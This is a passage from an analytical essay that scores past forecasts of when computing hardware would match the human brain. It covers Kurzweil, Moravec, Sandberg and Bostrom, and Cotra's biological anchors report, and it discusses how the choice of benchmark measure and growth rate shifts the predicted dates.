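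The supercomputer dates also seem to be for the wrong budget. Sandberg and Bostrom started from Roadrunner, a machine of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that cost around $100 million in 2008. Reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes three orders of magnitude, or 11 years, which gives 2019 as the date for another $100 million machine. For $1 million, their formula gives about 2026, 2041 and 2052.

Only the earliest forecast dates have passed. In 2019 the fastest supercomputer, Summit, ran at 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on HPL, about 15% of the 10¹⁸ needed for a spiking network. Fugaku passed 10¹⁸ on HPL-MxP in 2020, and Frontier did so on HPL in 2022. On HPCG, no machine has reached even 1/45 of that speed. The $1 million version of the forecast has failed on every measure so far, since even at 16-bit peak speed $1 million bought only 8.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at the start of 2026.

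The forecast of when $1 million would buy enough memory for a spiking network was also wrong. The network needs 8,000 terabytes, but Fugaku's nodes have only 4,866 in total, and the machine cost far more than $1 million.

The forecast from ordinary computers has done better, at least in 64-bit arithmetic. Its formula implies that $1,000 should have bought about 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s at the start of 2026. A twenty-fifth of a B200, the share that $1,000 would buy, has a 64-bit peak of 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or two-thirds of the forecast. Its 16-bit peak is 39 times the forecast. If 16-bit numbers are precise enough for a spiking network, the 2042 date moves to about 2033. The dates from 2029 onwards remain untested.

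Later work on brain emulation still often compares what a brain model needs with the peak speed of hardware. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) does this using 16-bit FLOP/s. It concludes that emulating a human brain with a moderately complex model, with five compartments per neuron, would need a cluster about as capable as Colossus, the largest cluster of the AI company xAI. But it also cites a study that found that memory bandwidth and delays in the links between processors were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron simulation tested. If so, a cluster with enough peak speed could still run the emulation too slowly.

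### Was Kurzweil right?

Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that a supercomputer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2010, and in 2005 that one would reach 10¹⁶ in the early 2010s. Japan's science ministry lists the leading machines by HPL score. The K computer scored 8.2 petaflop/s in 2011 and later just over 10, Sequoia scored 16 in 2012, and China's Tianhe-2 scored 34 in 2013.

| Forecast | Reading | What happened | Verdict |
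|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer with 10¹⁶, early 2010s | HPL | 2011 or 2012 | right |
| Supercomputer with 10¹⁶, early 2010s | HPCG | 2020 (Fugaku) | 6 to 10 years too early |
| Supercomputer with 2 × 10¹⁶, 2010 | HPL | 2013 (Tianhe-2) | 3 years too early |
| Supercomputer with 2 × 10¹⁶, 2010 | HPCG | 2026 (LineShine) | 16 years too early |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶, 2023 | 8-bit peak | 56 times too little in 2026 | too early |
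| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶, 2023 | 16-bit peak | 114 times too little in 2026 | too early |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶, 2023 | HPL | 7,400 times too little in 2026 | too early |

The supercomputer forecast Kurzweil made in 2005 was good if one calculation means one 64-bit operation in Linpack, but his forecast for a $1,000 machine has failed under every interpretation of 10¹⁶ in the table.

Replacing 10¹⁶ with 10¹⁴, the brain estimate in Kurzweil's 2024 book, changes most of these conclusions. By the lower estimate, supercomputers matched the brain no later than 2008, when Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on HPL, so his early-2010s date looks several years too late.

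If the threshold is 10¹⁴ operations per second, whether Kurzweil's forecast for the $1,000 machine holds depends on which chip the buyer chooses. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, provides 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per $1,000 at 16-bit peak, which makes his 2023 date about right or slightly late. At 32 bits it provides 5.2 × 10¹³, about half the threshold. In 2026, a B200 at the average price for AI chips falls a little short at 16 bits and short by a factor of 74 on HPL. None of these prices includes a complete computer.

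The choice between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ matters because the lower figure became prominent only after the forecast's 2023 date had passed. Kurzweil had already derived 10¹⁴ in 2005, so he didn't invent it to make the forecast look correct. But the formula that produced the 2023 date used 10¹⁶, so anyone scoring the forecast should use 10¹⁶ too.

The gap between the formula and the data has since widened. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* assumes that the growth rate keeps rising, so its curve reaches 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 by the start of 2026. That is about 1,250 times what $1,000 actually bought, measured at 16-bit peak speed. The appendix also predicts that one cent will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2037, which requires computing to become 100,000 times cheaper in the 14 years after 2023.

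A timeline in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, gives two more of Kurzweil's dates. One is 2025, when computers would simulate the entire human brain. He estimates that a detailed simulation requires 10¹⁹ calculations per second. El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier exceed that speed on HPL-MxP, but on HPL the fastest machine, LineShine, reaches 22% of it. The Digital Brain, a simulation with far fewer synapses than a real brain, ran at least 65 times slower than real time.

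In the entry for 2030, $1,000 buys as much computing power as a thousand human brains. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 16-bit peak speed per dollar would have to grow about tenfold every year from 2026 to the end of 2030 to reach that level, or about fourfold a year if a brain performs 10¹⁴. Epoch AI recently estimated its growth at 49% a year.

The accuracy of Moravec's forecast also depends on the measure. Yudkowsky (2021) recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, and credits him with nearly getting it right because the actual year was 2008. But Japan's Earth Simulator reached 3.6 × 10¹³ on the HPL benchmark in 2002, so by that measure Moravec was about eight years too cautious. Yudkowsky doesn't specify the measure behind the 2008 date.

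### Does exponential growth absorb the errors?

Kurzweil defended rough brain estimates by arguing that, with exponential growth, even a large error moves a forecast by only a few years. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise wrote that "exact numbers are not necessary", since a tenfold error added only about five years to their dates. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec claims that an error of three orders of magnitude adds just ten years.

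The argument is sound if the error is a constant factor and the trend is steady. Each order of magnitude of error then moves the crossing date by D years, where D is the number of years computing per dollar takes to grow tenfold. If D is four, mistaking Fugaku's HPL-MxP score for its HPL score, a factor of 4.5, moves the date by 2.6 years, which hardly matters for a forecast several decades ahead.

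The defence weakens as the error grows or the trend slows. An error of a thousandfold costs ten years only if D is about 3.3. For GPUs, where Epoch AI found D to be 8.2, it costs almost 25 years. With the full range of brain estimates, from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, the result depends heavily on which trend the forecaster believes:

| Growth in computing per dollar | Years between the crossings for 10¹² and 10²⁸ |
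|---|---|
| Kurzweil's accelerating formula | 43 (2010 to 2053) |
| Tenfold every 4 years | 64 |
| Tenfold every 4.9 years, the average on Kurzweil's chart since 2000 | 78 |
| Tenfold every 8.2 years, GPUs | 131 |
| Tenfold every 10 to 16 years, the cheapest hardware from 2011 to 2017 | 160 to 256 |

Kurzweil could treat errors in the brain estimate as minor partly because his formula assumed that growth would keep accelerating. A reader who doubts the acceleration has less reason to accept that these errors are minor. At the GPU rate, moving across even the narrower range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ shifts the forecast by about 16 years.

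The defence fails when measures grow at different rates, because the error is no longer a constant factor. If D is four years for both, 16-bit peak speed and HPCG reach the brain's score about 13 years apart, whatever that score is. At their own rates, they reach a score of 10¹⁶ in 2040 and 2079, 39 years apart. If the score is 10¹⁸, they reach it in 2054 and 2099, 45 years apart. Each extra order of magnitude in the brain's score widens the gap by three years.

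Sandberg and Bostrom found a more extreme case in the time a computer takes to fetch something from memory, which improved tenfold only every 18.9 years. At that rate, a thousandfold shortfall would take 57 years to close, compared with 11 at their supercomputer rate. If a measure stops improving, as processor clock speed did after 2004, it never reaches a higher target.

A forecast based on bandwidth or access time may be too pessimistic, because designers can partly work around slow improvement in either by using more processors in parallel. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested splitting an emulation among many processors, each with its own small memory, because memory capacity was growing faster than access speed. AI hardware has gone in that direction. But extra processors cost money and have to exchange more messages, so the budget and the network can also become limits.

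### What would a crossing mean for AI?

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, since scanning and modelling were improving exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he never put growth in understanding of the brain and growth in hardware on a common timescale. Fast progress in brain science doesn't by itself show that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

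In 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to fill this gap in a report for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The report used biology as a guide to forecast how much computation it would take to train an AI, measured as a total number of operations rather than a speed. As a simple example, a brain that performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. That is ten times the brain's total if the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, but only a thousandth of the total if it runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

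Cotra called such reference points biological anchors. They included the computation a person's brain performs over a lifetime and the computation behind the whole of evolution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the other inputs to the forecast of "transformative AI" as algorithmic progress, the falling cost of computation, and how much companies would spend on a single training run. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Cotra's report, gives the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

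*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this the most mechanistically rigorous approach to such forecasts, but warns that modest changes to the inputs can move the dates by decades. The input that went wrong was the growth rate of "effective compute", which is the number of operations available for training multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

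The retrospective puts the required increase at about twelve orders of magnitude. That takes 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and 12 years at 10.7-fold. At either rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than two years. Exponential growth therefore does make the forecast date insensitive to errors in that estimate, and the forecast missed for a different reason.

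That reason also depended on a choice of measure. Cotra estimated algorithmic progress mainly from a study of image classifiers, which found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 program, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. This is an improvement of about 70% a year, but Cotra lowered it to roughly 30% because real tasks might be harder to optimise. The true figure for leading AI models was about 200%. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where few improvements remain, and a hard one. With updated growth rates, a closely related model by Tom Davidson gives a date of 2030.

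Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that no better choice of inputs could fix the method. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, so Yudkowsky sees no better reason to forecast from operations per second. Comparing computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how a brain computes than about how it uses energy.

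On this view, the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and the brain provides at most one data point, the computing power needed using evolution's methods. Yudkowsky also argues that a skilled designer could need fewer operations than a brain uses, because a chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second and a neuron only about a hundred.

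The imaginary Moravec replies that evolution designed the brain blindly, so engineers with the same computing power shouldn't find it that hard to do as well. Yudkowsky answers that supercomputers should then already match the vision and agility of spiders. This is a fair answer to the claim that machines will soon match a brain's abilities once they match its computing power. It is less effective against the weaker claim that the brain's computing power is a reasonable guess, within a few orders of magnitude, at how much a machine would need.

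Events since 2021 partly support both Yudkowsky and Cotra. Yudkowsky expected new ideas to overturn the calculation, but the retrospective argues that this hasn't happened. Progress has followed measurable trends in computation, much as Cotra assumed. But when algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a fixed result falls about tenfold every two years. Yudkowsky described this falling requirement, which has dropped faster than hardware prices and which forecasts based on a fixed figure for the brain leave out.

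Tracking the cost of results avoids the brain estimate. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. By comparison, the performance per dollar of AI hardware improves by about 50% a year.

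The cost of a correct answer is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, since it reflects hardware, algorithms and everything else that makes the answer cheaper. But how fast it falls depends on the test. In the science example, the cost fell 750-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study by Erol and colleagues of two sets of competition mathematics problems, in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024. At those rates, a tenfold fall takes under nine months on MATH 500 and almost two years on AIME 2024.
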